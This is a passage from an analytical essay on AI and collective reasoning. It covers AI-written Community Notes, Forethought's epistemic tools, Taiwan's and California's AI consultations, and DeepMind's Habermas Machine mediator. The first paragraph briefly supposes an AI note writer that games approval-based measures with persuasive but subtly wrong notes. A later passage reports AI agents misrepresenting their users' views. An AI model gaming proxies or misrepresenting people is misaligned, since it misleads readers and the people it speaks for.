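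Raters most often criticised AI notes as unnecessary. R Street cites a note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, on a post that was only a joke. A larger concern is that the quota and most of the Community Writer's components reward raters' approval, which is only a proxy for truth. These evaluations of AI notes also rely mainly on ratings, and Allen's accuracy study predates AI writers. An AI system that learned to write persuasive notes with subtle errors could do well on all these measures.

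Authorship has also become concentrated. A Columbia Journalism Review article on the early months reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Keith Coleman, who leads the programme at X, replied that people clearly value these notes. Miller and colleagues also stress that users, not X or an AI, decide which notes appear. Users do make the final choice, but whoever writes the notes decides which posts and errors they get to vote on.

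People still write notes. In June 2026, 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI-written note, and Miller and colleagues say that human writers often do well on topics that move fast or need nuance.

### Meta and other platforms

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems. Meta started with X's open-source algorithm, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a submission to the board that reviews its moderation decisions. Meta's notes now appear on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States, and in September 2026 the company was starting tests in 16 Latin American countries. According to Meta's guide, *Community Notes*, a note does not limit how widely a post can spread. People who shared or commented on the post before the note appeared may get a notification, which partly makes up for the note's delay. Advertisements are exempt from notes.

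Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States when it introduced notes. This is probably the clearest example of Community Notes influencing a decision, and it may weaken the notes. AI note writers on X often cite Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. Volunteers also draw on professional work, especially when a false claim has circulated before. If platforms stop paying for that work, note writers could have less of it to cite.

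### Divisive claims and coordinated rating

Community Notes is least likely to display corrections where they might matter most. In R Street's data, X displayed only 5.7% of human-written notes on political subjects. Some of the others were surely wrong or unnecessary. But the algorithm also withholds a true correction if one side refuses to accept it, just as it withholds a false note that only one side likes. When no note appears, readers cannot tell whether the post was accurate, nobody checked it, or a correction failed to win agreement.

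Defenders can reply that a platform would lose one side's trust by overriding it, and Drolsbach's results suggest that people across the political spectrum do trust the notes they see. Better writing may also help more political notes get displayed. X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on politics, nearly three times the rate for human notes, and raters were less likely to fault AI notes for bias or speculation. Some of the gap may come from the posts the AI writers chose. However well a note is written, it won't be displayed if one side rejects the fact itself.

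Partisans can also organise to block a note. In one case described in a Columbia Journalism Review article, a conspiracy account called Shadow of Ezra claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin shots. A note refuting this earned helpful status within about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost that status. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, found at least twenty other such appeals from this channel or another. The article does not establish that the subscribers caused the change.

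The model shows why such a campaign could work. If right-wing raters all followed a call to reject note B, its ratings would look exactly like note A's and its term would drop from 0.6 to 0.1. Extra approval from the left could not restore it. Bridging makes it hard for one side to get a note approved on its own, but it also gives each side something close to a veto.

Platforms can make manipulation harder. Meta, for example, ignores a contributor's ratings until they have submitted ten. X publishes its notes and ratings, so outsiders can look for suspicious patterns, but they will usually find such patterns only after a note has disappeared.

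The defenders have a better case on slowness. The Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where both it and someone else proposed a note. During R Street's study, the wait for a decision on AI notes also fell from about seven and a half hours to about five, though that is still long for a post that spreads in an hour.

### Forethought's sketches for collective epistemics

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, wants to extend this approach well beyond social media. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) collects Forethought's proposals, including a group on "collective epistemics", or how a society works out what is true and whom to trust. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes that group's five tools.

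| Tool | What it would do | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Show context that readers of different views find helpful, on any website | Getting browsers and platforms to adopt it |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Mark loaded language and misused citations as people read or write | The cost of checking every sentence |
| Reliability tracking | Show how often a public figure's past claims, predictions and promises held up | Judging vague or disputed statements fairly |
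| Epistemic virtue evals | Test AI systems for bias, flattery and overconfidence | Finding measures that developers cannot game |
| Provenance tracing | Follow a claim back through its citations to the original evidence | Errors that build up along the chain |

In the first of these, Forethought suggests that Community Notes use AI to predict whether a broad range of readers would find a note helpful, and show the note before they have rated it. Their ratings would later serve as a check. This would remove most of the delay, but readers would at first be relying on a model's prediction of agreement, and wrong predictions would do harm in the same early hours when misinformation does.

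Reliability tracking has the most obvious use in AI policy, where company leaders, campaigners and researchers make confident predictions. The software would collect a person's public statements, date them and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would compare the claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events and the promises with what the person did. Readers would see a separate rating for each type of statement and could inspect the rating method. A legislator considering whether to slow AI training could look up whether a laboratory had kept its safety commitments.

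Forethought thinks this is more or less feasible already and that early prototypes exist. It estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and several hundred dollars, depending on the depth of the analysis. Vague statements are a harder problem. If an executive says that AI will "transform" work within two years, the verdict depends on what counts as transformation. Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible readings, but someone still has to decide which readings are plausible and how much weight to give each. On controversial subjects, it would let users choose which sources to trust, so two users could see different ratings for the same person.

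A good record may also be weak evidence that someone can judge the questions that matter most. Correctly predicting next year's benchmark scores, for example, doesn't show that a person can judge the risk of an unprecedented accident. People could protect their ratings by sticking to safe statements or deleting old ones, so Forethought wants the tool to track deletions and how interesting a person's claims are.

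Developers of such a tracker would need a dated archive of statements, software that reliably extracts claims from them, and a scoring method that outsiders can audit. They would also have to prepare for lawsuits, and for unreliable speakers who attack the ratings or set up rival ones. Forethought recommends starting with single statements and improving the method until engaged reviewers find it highly reliable, then choosing a small group of users with a pressing need. Financial firms that trade on what companies say are one candidate.

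Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changed incentives, since people have a reason to avoid falsehoods they know will damage their reputation. Evidence from X casts some doubt on this, because corrected authors didn't lose followers or change their posting habits. A tracker would attach a lasting record to the person, which might deter people more than a note on a single post, but only if their audience looked at the record and cared about it.

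No known decision about AI has relied on Community Notes or on any of the tools Forethought describes. Forethought names no such decision, and research on Community Notes has mostly focused on ratings, sharing and belief. For now, a note could at most correct a factual error in the debate, such as a misquoted test result for a new model, if both sides were willing to accept the correction.

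## Two governments that consulted the public on AI: Taiwan in 2024 and California in 2026

In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry gathered about 450 people online to discuss AI, false information and fraudulent advertising. In 2026, California invited every resident to comment on AI and work, and about 2,700 took part. Both governments also made decisions about AI in the months around their consultations, so the dates help show which decisions the public could have influenced.

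### Deliberative Polling with an automated moderator

Taiwan used Deliberative Polling, James Fishkin's method of surveying a random sample of people before and after they deliberate. *California Considers*, a report on an earlier event in California by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, describes the steps. Participants answer the first survey confidentially when the organisers first contact them, before they have studied the subject. At the event they move between moderated small groups and plenary sessions where they can question experts and policymakers. The lab has directed more than 120 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

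The two surveys show how much participants' opinions changed, but not why. Some organisers therefore also survey a control group of similar people who do not attend. Suppose support for making platforms compensate scam victims rises from 50% to 65% among participants, but also rises from 50% to 58% in the control group because a large fraud was in the news that week. Attending the event would then account for about 7 of the 15 points.

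Moderators are a large part of the cost, since 450 people in groups of ten need 45 of them. Stanford's online platform uses software instead. Participants meet by video and queue to speak for a fixed time. The software also prompts people who have been silent, moves the group through the agenda and lets members report abuse. These features should help if Yang and Sandberg are right that groups do better when everyone speaks for roughly the same time.

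Most of these functions are simple rules that participants can see working, so the moderator is closer to being a well-understood tool than a language model that summarises a debate would be. It is also more limited than a good human moderator. A timer can give a shy person 45 seconds to speak, but it can't detect that she has stopped disagreeing because the others are hostile.

### Taiwan's assembly on fraudulent adverts

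By early 2024, Taiwanese social media users were seeing many adverts in which AI-made likenesses of well-known people promoted fake investments. The digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to about 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. It selected about 450 of the volunteers to form a group that resembled the population. They met on Stanford's platform on 23 March, in groups of about ten.

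Only about one in 440 of the people who received a text took part, so the usual margin of error for a random sample is a poor guide to how representative they were. The ministry could match participants to the population on characteristics such as age and region, but not on trust in government or willingness to spend a Saturday taking part.

Random invitations still have an advantage over an open website. Only people who had received a text could volunteer for the assembly, so an advertising company or a campaign group could not fill it with supporters. vTaiwan's Uber consultation lacked this protection because anyone could join.

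The participants considered what platforms should have to do about false information and fraud, including checking who was behind an advert. Tang has since said that more than 85% of participants supported the main measures. That figure describes support after the discussion, so it does not show how many people changed their minds. If 80% had supported the measures beforehand, the assembly would mainly have confirmed existing support. Legislators might still find that useful when large platforms oppose a bill.

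In July 2024 the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which requires large advertising platforms to verify who places and pays for adverts and to remove fraudulent ones. A platform that fails to do so can share liability for victims' losses. Tang presents the law as a result of the assembly, and the timing and content fit that account. But in 2023 Taiwan had already amended its law on investment advice to put similar duties on platforms that carry investment adverts. The assembly therefore probably did not supply the central idea. More plausibly, it helped the government extend an existing rule by showing that a cross-section of the public accepted it.

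Tang, the former minister who organised the assembly, also says that fraudulent adverts have since fallen by more than 90%. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how officials counted the adverts. For example, the number of adverts that users report could fall because scammers had found less recognisable formats. Victims' losses could also stay high if scammers moved from adverts to private messages. Researchers could test the claim independently by recording the adverts shown to a random panel of users before and after the law took effect, and comparing them with adverts in a country without such a law. Even a clear fall would be evidence only that the law's rules worked, not that the government's way of consulting on them did.

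### California opens Engaged California to everyone

California modelled its programme, Engaged California, partly on Taiwan's work. The state's Office of Data and Innovation runs it, with Stanford's lab among the advisers. The programme had two smaller pilots, one with people affected by the Los Angeles fires and one with state employees, before Governor Gavin Newsom opened it to all Californians on 7 May 2026. In *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, his office described two phases. Residents would first answer questions online about AI in their work, its effect on the economy and what government should do. A smaller group "reflective of the California workforce" would then discuss the ideas live. The aim was to find actions that people could agree on.

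The work took longer than its organisers had expected. Jeffery Marino, who directs the Office of Data and Innovation, and Micah Weinberg, who helped design the programme, wrote in the Los Angeles Times in May that the survey would run until the end of the month and the discussions would take place in June. According to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), the survey closed on 2 July and the small-group discussions followed. Marino had planned to publish the report in September, but it came out on 13 October, just over five months after the launch.

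Engaged California counts more than 2,700 participants across the surveys and live discussions, or roughly one in 15,000 Californians. A random sample of that size would be large enough for an accurate poll, but these participants chose to take part. Marino told Government Technology, in *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*, that the quality of the results depended on how well the state publicised the consultation. His staff had a dashboard that showed which regions and industries were missing, so they could direct publicity there. Public Democracy LA also helped with the work.

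The programme's descriptions of the discussion groups differ. Marino and Weinberg promised a "random and representative set of people". In *California wants to hear from you*, the California Office of Data and Innovation said it would hold a lottery among people who had answered the questionnaire and said they were interested. Choosing at random from volunteers is a much weaker form of random selection than choosing from the public.

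Suppose half of all Californians expect AI to harm their job prospects, but 70% of those who sign up do. A fair lottery among the volunteers will produce groups in which, on average, 70% expect harm. Drawing more names only brings the result closer to 70%. The state collected each person's industry, age, gender, race and ethnicity, so it could choose a group that matched the workforce on those characteristics. That would correct the bias only as far as those characteristics explain who is worried about AI.

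The sign-up page may also have made people who read it before answering more likely to write about harm. An earlier version (Engaged California, 2026) introduced the subject with a list of concerns, including whether AI would displace educated workers, eliminate entry-level jobs or widen the wage gap. The list included no possible benefits, such as higher pay or less tedious work.

California's discussions also differed from Taiwan's in form. The office planned facilitated video meetings on topics taken from the questionnaire answers. Neither the launch announcement nor the office's description mentions repeating a survey afterwards. Without a second survey, an organiser can report what people concluded but can't measure whether hearing each other changed their views.

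### What the language model did with the comments

Staff at the Office of Data and Innovation used a language model to help them analyse the thousands of written answers, according to Government Technology. While the consultation was open, they could ask the model questions about the comments in ordinary language, such as which themes were emerging. After the consultation closed, the model helped to categorise and synthesise the comments for the report.

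*How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* is the office's fuller account of the same two uses in an earlier consultation. It covers 2,477 comments from 1,469 people. The staff first planned to rank the most popular solutions by having the model extract a problem and a solution from each comment, then counting how often each solution occurred. This failed because the comments were long and many contained several ideas tied to particular circumstances, so the model could not turn them into items similar enough to count.

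The staff gave up the ranking and sorted the comments by subject instead. Researchers read a random sample and used it to write a list of categories. The final list had 10 themes and 65 subthemes. The model then applied the categories to the remaining comments. Data engineers compared its labels with the researchers', checked random comments and looked for themes that it used too often. Most comments received four subthemes or fewer, but the model sometimes attached all 65 to a comment it could not classify. The staff rewrote the model's instructions with clearer definitions and labelled the last difficult cases by hand.

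These checks matter most for unusual views. If ten comments wrongly received every label, they would double the apparent size of a subtheme that only ten people raised, but hardly affect one that 500 raised. The engineers' search for overused labels could catch this kind of error.

Researchers can also miss a rare idea before the model labels any comments. If they build their categories from 250 comments, and one comment in 200 contains a certain proposal, there is about a 29% chance (0.995^250) that none of the 250 mentions it. The proposal may then have no category of its own, and the model will file it under a broader one. Comparing the model's labels with the researchers' labels would not reveal the omission, because both use the same categories. One remedy is to have people read the comments that fit the categories worst and add categories where needed.

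In his article for Carnegie on automated summaries, Weinberg wanted independent tests of whether such tools preserve dissenting and rare views. Outsiders can run a test of this kind on the programme he helped design, because the office has released its project data, code and methods and keeps old versions of its instructions to the model. They can rerun the sorting with a different list of categories and see whether the main themes still appear.

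### What participants asked for

Three themes had the strongest support, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), which summarises the governor's announcement. Participants wanted accountability for AI companies that cause harm, protection for people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and rules about where and how AI can be used safely. Individual suggestions included more openness about data centres, bias testing before a model's release, and a requirement that companies "open up their black box" and support more peer-reviewed research.

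None of the three themes is specifically about employment, although the state had asked about work and the economy. People may have used the final question, on what government should do, to raise whatever worried them most about AI. Or the categories may have been broad enough to include proposals about jobs. For example, a demand that employers tell workers when software assesses them could count as a rule about safe use. The published comments could show which explanation is right.

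The themes are also too general to settle a policy, a problem that Polis had in Taiwan. Almost everyone can accept that companies should be held responsible for harm, but a legislator drafting a bill has to decide whether a developer is liable when a customer misuses its model, and whether following an industry standard is a defence. Marino and Weinberg had presented the consultation as a way to test trade-offs such as whether to tax the AI industry or protect California's lead in it. The three themes do not show which of those the participants preferred.

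A conventional survey can measure broad support. Route Fifty's *California's 'digital democracy' initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026) cites a poll by the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, in which 92% of 1,588 respondents favoured transparency and accountability requirements for employers who use AI. The federation has an interest in the result, but the poll shows how easily people agree when asked a general question about accountability. A consultation has to produce something more specific to justify its extra cost, such as a compromise that people accept after hearing what it would require of them.

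### Which decisions came before the report

Newsom signed an executive order on AI and the workforce on 21 May, two weeks after the launch. It instructs state departments and agencies to incorporate the consultation's findings "to the extent practicable". Newsom announced the same day that the results would help inform every activity under the order (Governor of California, 2026). Few consultations are backed by such an instruction, but this one is loose, because an agency can ignore a finding and say it was impracticable to incorporate. A stricter order would require each agency to publish which findings it used and why it rejected the others.

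The timetable limits what the October report can have influenced.

| Date in 2026 | The consultation | Other state action |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Questionnaire opens | |
| 21 May | | Newsom signs the order on AI and the workforce |
| 25 June | | The state releases a report and database under that order |
| 2 July | Questionnaire closes and discussions follow | |
| 31 August | | Legislature passes dozens of AI and privacy bills |
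| 30 September | | Deadline for Newsom to sign or veto them |
| 13 October | Report published | |
| 18 November | | Expert recommendations on AI safety published |

The Governor of California (2026) released the workforce report and database on 25 June, a week before the questionnaire closed. The legislature also finished its work for the year before the consultation's report appeared. Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major AI and privacy bills that reached him, according to *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (National Law Review, 2026). One of them, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess whether AI systems are safe. The October announcement listed SB 813 as part of the policy framework that the public's recommendations would add to.

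Another of these laws, SB 947 (the "No Robo Bosses Act"), dealt directly with the subject of the questionnaire. The bill was meant to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers. *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the state's union federation sponsored it and the business group CalChamber led the opposition. Newsom signed it on 30 September. Two weeks later, after the main decision on this point had been made, legislators could have read a report on what the public wanted.

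Staff could query the comments from May onwards, without waiting for the report, and someone in the governor's office may have seen a summary before the signing deadline. No public account describes this happening, though, and the report itself came out after the deadline.

### The November recommendations

The largest step since October is a set of recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November. They would let the state set minimum safety standards, require independent checks throughout a model's development, order an emergency shutdown, and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The news organisation CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that they would also cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Most of the recommendations need legislation.

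Some of the recommendations resemble what participants wanted. Independent testing would partly meet the demand for checks before release, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. None of the recommendations CalMatters lists clearly addresses the theme of resource use, although bills Newsom signed in September included protections for people living near data centres.

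This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because the recommendations have another documented origin. Newsom convened a panel of four experts under a separate order in September, after AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on governments, banks and companies. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office credits those experts and two state bodies, the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services. The panel could have written much the same recommendations without the public report. The Government Operations Agency also helps run Engaged California, but this shows only that its staff could have passed the findings on.

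Electoral pressure is another explanation. Walters (2026), in *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA*, cites an NBC poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote in the November midterms. Newsom had long been reluctant to regulate the industry strictly, and Walters links his change of position to the public backlash and a likely run for president. Politicians can already learn from that poll that voters want action, so the 2,700 comments would matter more for choosing among possible actions.

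Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Becerra calls the expert panel's work his starting point in a statement that the governor's office reproduced in *What they are saying* (2026). According to Walters, Newsom has said he is willing to call a special legislative session on AI.

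The consultation may have more effect on employment policy, where the May order applies. The state told Route Fifty that the public's input would help it develop an AI action plan. A plan that cited specific findings and explained what officials changed because of them would be better evidence of the consultation's effect than the current record. Marino told Route Fifty that residents often feel their comments go "into a black box", and that the state has to show what it does with them to rebuild trust.

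### Claims about the earlier pilots

Marino and Weinberg write that outside scholars evaluate each use of Engaged California, but much of the published praise comes from people connected to the programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose California office helps lead the programme's development, concluded that the wildfire pilot helped people see their contributions as productive. It also conceded that the effect of public participation in California is not always clear, especially since one party has dominated state politics for so long.

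Accounts of that pilot give different participation figures. The governor's office refers to "thousands of local voices". Marino and Weinberg count more than 900 people who logged on and more than 1,300 comments, while the Office of Data and Innovation says it invited more than 3,000 residents and received over 2,500 comments between March and August 2025. These figures may cover different periods or measure different things. Accounts of the outcome also differ. Marino and Weinberg write that participants weighed 19 policy options, while the governor's announcement refers to 19 "recommendations for government action". The Office of Data and Innovation mentions an action plan with five top needs.

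The difference between options and recommendations affects which decisions can be credited to the pilot. If participants voted on 19 options and chose five priorities, an official who adopted one of the other 14 would not be following their advice. Marino and Weinberg say the plan is "visibly shaping decisions" about burying power lines, fire-resistant building standards and faster permits. Fire safety experts and residents had reasons to want all of these anyway. To show that the pilot made a difference, an evaluator would have to find a decision that officials had planned to make another way, or a project they gave higher priority because of the vote.

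The governor's office also argues that the number of comments per person in the two pilots shows that people invest in a process when they feel heard. The employees' consultation averaged about 1.7 comments per person. But the employees commented before they could know whether anyone would act on what they wrote, so the figure is better evidence of how much they had to say than of whether they felt heard.

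A better evaluation of the AI consultation would be fairly cheap. Researchers could compare the 2,700 participants with respondents to a representative survey, such as the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) survey of Californians' views on AI. They could also send the report to participants, including those with minority views, and ask whether it represents what they wrote.

### Fifty cases of AI in public participation

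A 2026 review by the OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung covers 50 cases in 22 countries. It distinguishes nine uses of AI: making sense of comments, preparing information, translation, transcription, virtual assistance, facilitation, moderation, simulation and designing the process itself (Bertelsmann Stiftung 2026). Making sense of comments, virtual assistance and translation are the most common.

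California used a language model to sort comments, which is the most common kind of use. Taiwan used an automated moderator to facilitate discussion, which affects a consultation at an earlier stage. Sorting mistakes can be corrected as long as the original comments survive, but if an automated moderator runs a meeting badly and someone never gets to speak, there is no record of what they would have said.

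The review's examples suggest that AI can make consultation faster and larger. In 2024 a tool used in Cambridge, England, cut the time taken to analyse written responses by about half. That year the Finnish innovation agency Sitra used Polis to let more than 18,000 people, about one Finn in 310, take part in a national consultation called "What do you think, Finland?" Relative to population, Finland's turnout was nearly fifty times California's, although California's questionnaire took more effort than Polis, where participants vote on short statements.

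Neither result shows that a government made a different decision. Halving the analysis time helps a city that has to read every response. It could also help in California, where the Office of Data and Innovation is helping the state's environmental agency with a backlog of public comments that nobody has examined. But even when officials can read the comments, they must also be willing to change a plan and have time to do so. In California, the legislative calendar alone meant that public input could not affect most of the year's decisions.

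The Bertelsmann Stiftung warns of biased data, opaque systems, the exclusion of people less comfortable with technology, and dependence on proprietary software. It advises governments to set clear limits on the use of AI, train staff and involve citizens in overseeing the tools. California's open code and data address some of these concerns. They do less to include people who never heard about the questionnaire, and publishing the code puts no pressure on an agency that ignores the findings.

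## The Habermas Machine: a language model that drafts common ground

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is an AI mediator. Members of a small group each write what they think about a political question, and the system drafts a statement that all of them might endorse. Stanford's automated moderator only manages a discussion, and California's language model sorted comments that people had already written. The Habermas Machine has more influence over the result than either because it writes the text the group may agree on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

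### From private opinions to a group statement

Participants never talk to each other. The method copies what professional mediators call a caucus, in which the mediator meets each party privately before proposing something that all of them could accept. In a typical session, five people spent about an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question went through the same steps:

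1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
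6. Each person privately criticises that statement. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised versions, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the best original statement and the best revision.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model, with further training on data from 2,473 people. The drafting model learned from statements that participants had rated highly, and the ranking model learned from the order in which they had placed statements. For each person, the ranking model gives every statement a score, s. The chance that the person prefers statement X to statement Y then depends on the difference between the two scores:

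chance of preferring X = 1 / (1 + e^-(s_X - s_Y))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The model works out the scores from what the person wrote, so a vague opinion gives it little information.

### How the voting rule picks a winner

The system uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements two at a time. Suppose five people are discussing whether to cap the computing power used in AI training, and the drafting model has produced four statements. A proposes a permanent cap. B proposes a cap that lapses after a year unless legislators renew it. C is B in slightly different words. D proposes a duty to report serious incidents, with no cap.

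| Person | Predicted ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, C, B, D |
| 3 | B, C, D, A |
| 4 | C, B, D, A |
| 5 | D, B, C, A |

If only first choices counted, A would win with two votes, although three of the five people rank it last. The supporters of a one-year cap split their votes between B and C. In head-to-head comparisons, B beats both A and C by 3 to 2, and D by 4 to 1, so the Schulze method picks B. This protection against split votes matters because a language model asked for 16 drafts will probably write several that are nearly the same.

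Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Among seven people, X might beat Y by 5 to 2, Y beat Z by 5 to 2, and Z beat X by 4 to 3. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, each as strong as its narrowest win. The chain from X to Z through Y has a strength of 5, while Z's direct win over X has a strength of 4, so X ranks above Z. X's direct win over Y has a strength of 5, while the chain from Y back to X through Z has a strength of 4, so X also ranks above Y and wins overall.

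The rule uses only the order of preferences, so nobody gains by exaggerating how much they dislike a statement. But unlike Polis, it does not use bridging. If three of five people rank the same statement first, that statement wins every comparison by at least 3 to 2, however strongly the other two object. A minority has to rely mainly on the drafting model and the round of criticism to have its views reflected.

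### The 2024 results

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

This is a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals, in an experiment that left out the round of criticism. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

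Criticism improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they simply preferred the latest statement, the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the criticisms. Participants ranked these lower than the revisions that used the criticisms.

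The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. They used an index that subtracts the percentage of members on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side, so a group split 3 to 2 scores 20 and a group split 4 to 1 scores 60. The index rose by about eight points on average. When one member of a five-person group joins the majority, the index rises by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

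The index did not change when 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. However, groups also seemed to converge in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The convergence may therefore come from having a mediator hear everyone privately and propose a shared text, which a human could also do.

Opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. To see whether the statements neglected minorities, the researchers used software to place each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. Minorities made up 29% of the members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so criticism gave dissenters some extra influence over the wording.

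### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online platform for paid research. For a more representative test, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits members for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people who together matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups.

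The groups again became less divided, and on five questions opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support also rose for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions, but the evidence for these rises was weaker. Views on Brexit did not change.

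The event lacked some important parts of a citizens' assembly. Participants heard no experts, and they saw each other's reasons only through the text the machine drafted. The discussions also had no political consequences. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the discussions had such consequences. They describe no public decision that has used the system.

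### Scaling up from five people

These results come from data collected in 2023 with models that are now several generations old. The small ranking model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model without special training for the task, but it may not do better than newer models.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) ask whether the system could ease Fishkin's trilemma between participation, deliberation and equality. A person can mediate between five people about as well as the machine, but cannot combine a thousand opinions. A modern language model can read that many at once, but it is unknown whether it would combine them well, because the experiments stopped at groups of five. Tessler and colleagues warn that a large group might get a short, bland statement, and that nobody could easily check whether the model had invented some of the opinions behind it.

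In their most detailed proposal, a thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find a statement for each table, combine those into ten cluster statements, and then combine the cluster statements into a final one. People could read the statements at every level and see where a point had dropped out.

Layers could also hide a minority. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents oppose any cap on AI training, and one sits at each table. Nine people can outvote the tenth at every table, and if the table statements leave out the objection, the clusters will never see it. A model given all 1,000 opinions together would at least receive 100 similar objections. Organisers could reduce the risk by sending each table's main objection up with its statement.

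### Habermolt: AI agents that deliberate for people

Even with an AI mediator, people have to spend time writing opinions and reading drafts. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that removes most of this work. An AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It then checks at regular intervals for open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements and can add one of its own. The site picks the winner using the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever someone edits an agent's contribution.

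By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions. The agents' opinions were too similar to each other. On a scale of textual similarity where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those based on a fresh interview about the topic averaged 0.649, although there were only 33 of the latter. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agent-written opinions opened with the same four words. Longer notes about a user did not make the opinions more distinctive. The language models' own tendencies may have displaced what users thought.

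Users can correct their agents, and the site sends them a weekly email about an action that may have misrepresented them. Even so, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. A correction also changes only the agent's future actions, so its earlier contributions to similar discussions stay wrong unless the user finds and edits each one.

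Low and colleagues also found that statements that represent a group well can be hard to act on, a problem Polis shares. They compared ten ways of producing a statement and had two language models judge the results. The site's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents, but these scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but one judge found its statements much less representative. A group deciding how to slow AI training therefore can't judge a mediator by approval alone, because a statement that names who must do what, and by when, gives people something to reject.

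### What outsiders can check

The Habermas Machine is only partly understood, because nobody can fully explain the drafting model's choices. But anyone can follow its steps, and anyone with the rankings can recalculate the vote by hand. DeepMind has also published the questions and data from the experiments.

The predicted rankings are also hard to explain. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election, which relies on these rankings, contributed most to the high approval of the system's statements. Language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or another language. If so, the simulated election would misrepresent those people's preferences more often, even though it counts everyone's vote equally. Participants can catch some of these errors because they rank the final few statements themselves,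 but they cannot bring back a statement that the simulated election has already eliminated.

Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings. Organisers could also keep all 16 drafts, run the same opinions through the system again, and see how much the winning draft changes. If removing one person's opinion changed none of the drafts, that person would have grounds to complain. These tests would show how the system tends to fail, but they wouldn't explain any single choice.

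The system has some known weaknesses. It does not check facts, so a group that shares a false belief may get a well-written statement of it. It also relies on people being sincere. Someone who learns how it responds could exaggerate an opinion to pull the drafts in one direction. Ranking would not prevent this, because the exaggeration would affect which drafts people had to rank.

### Could a mediator steer the group?

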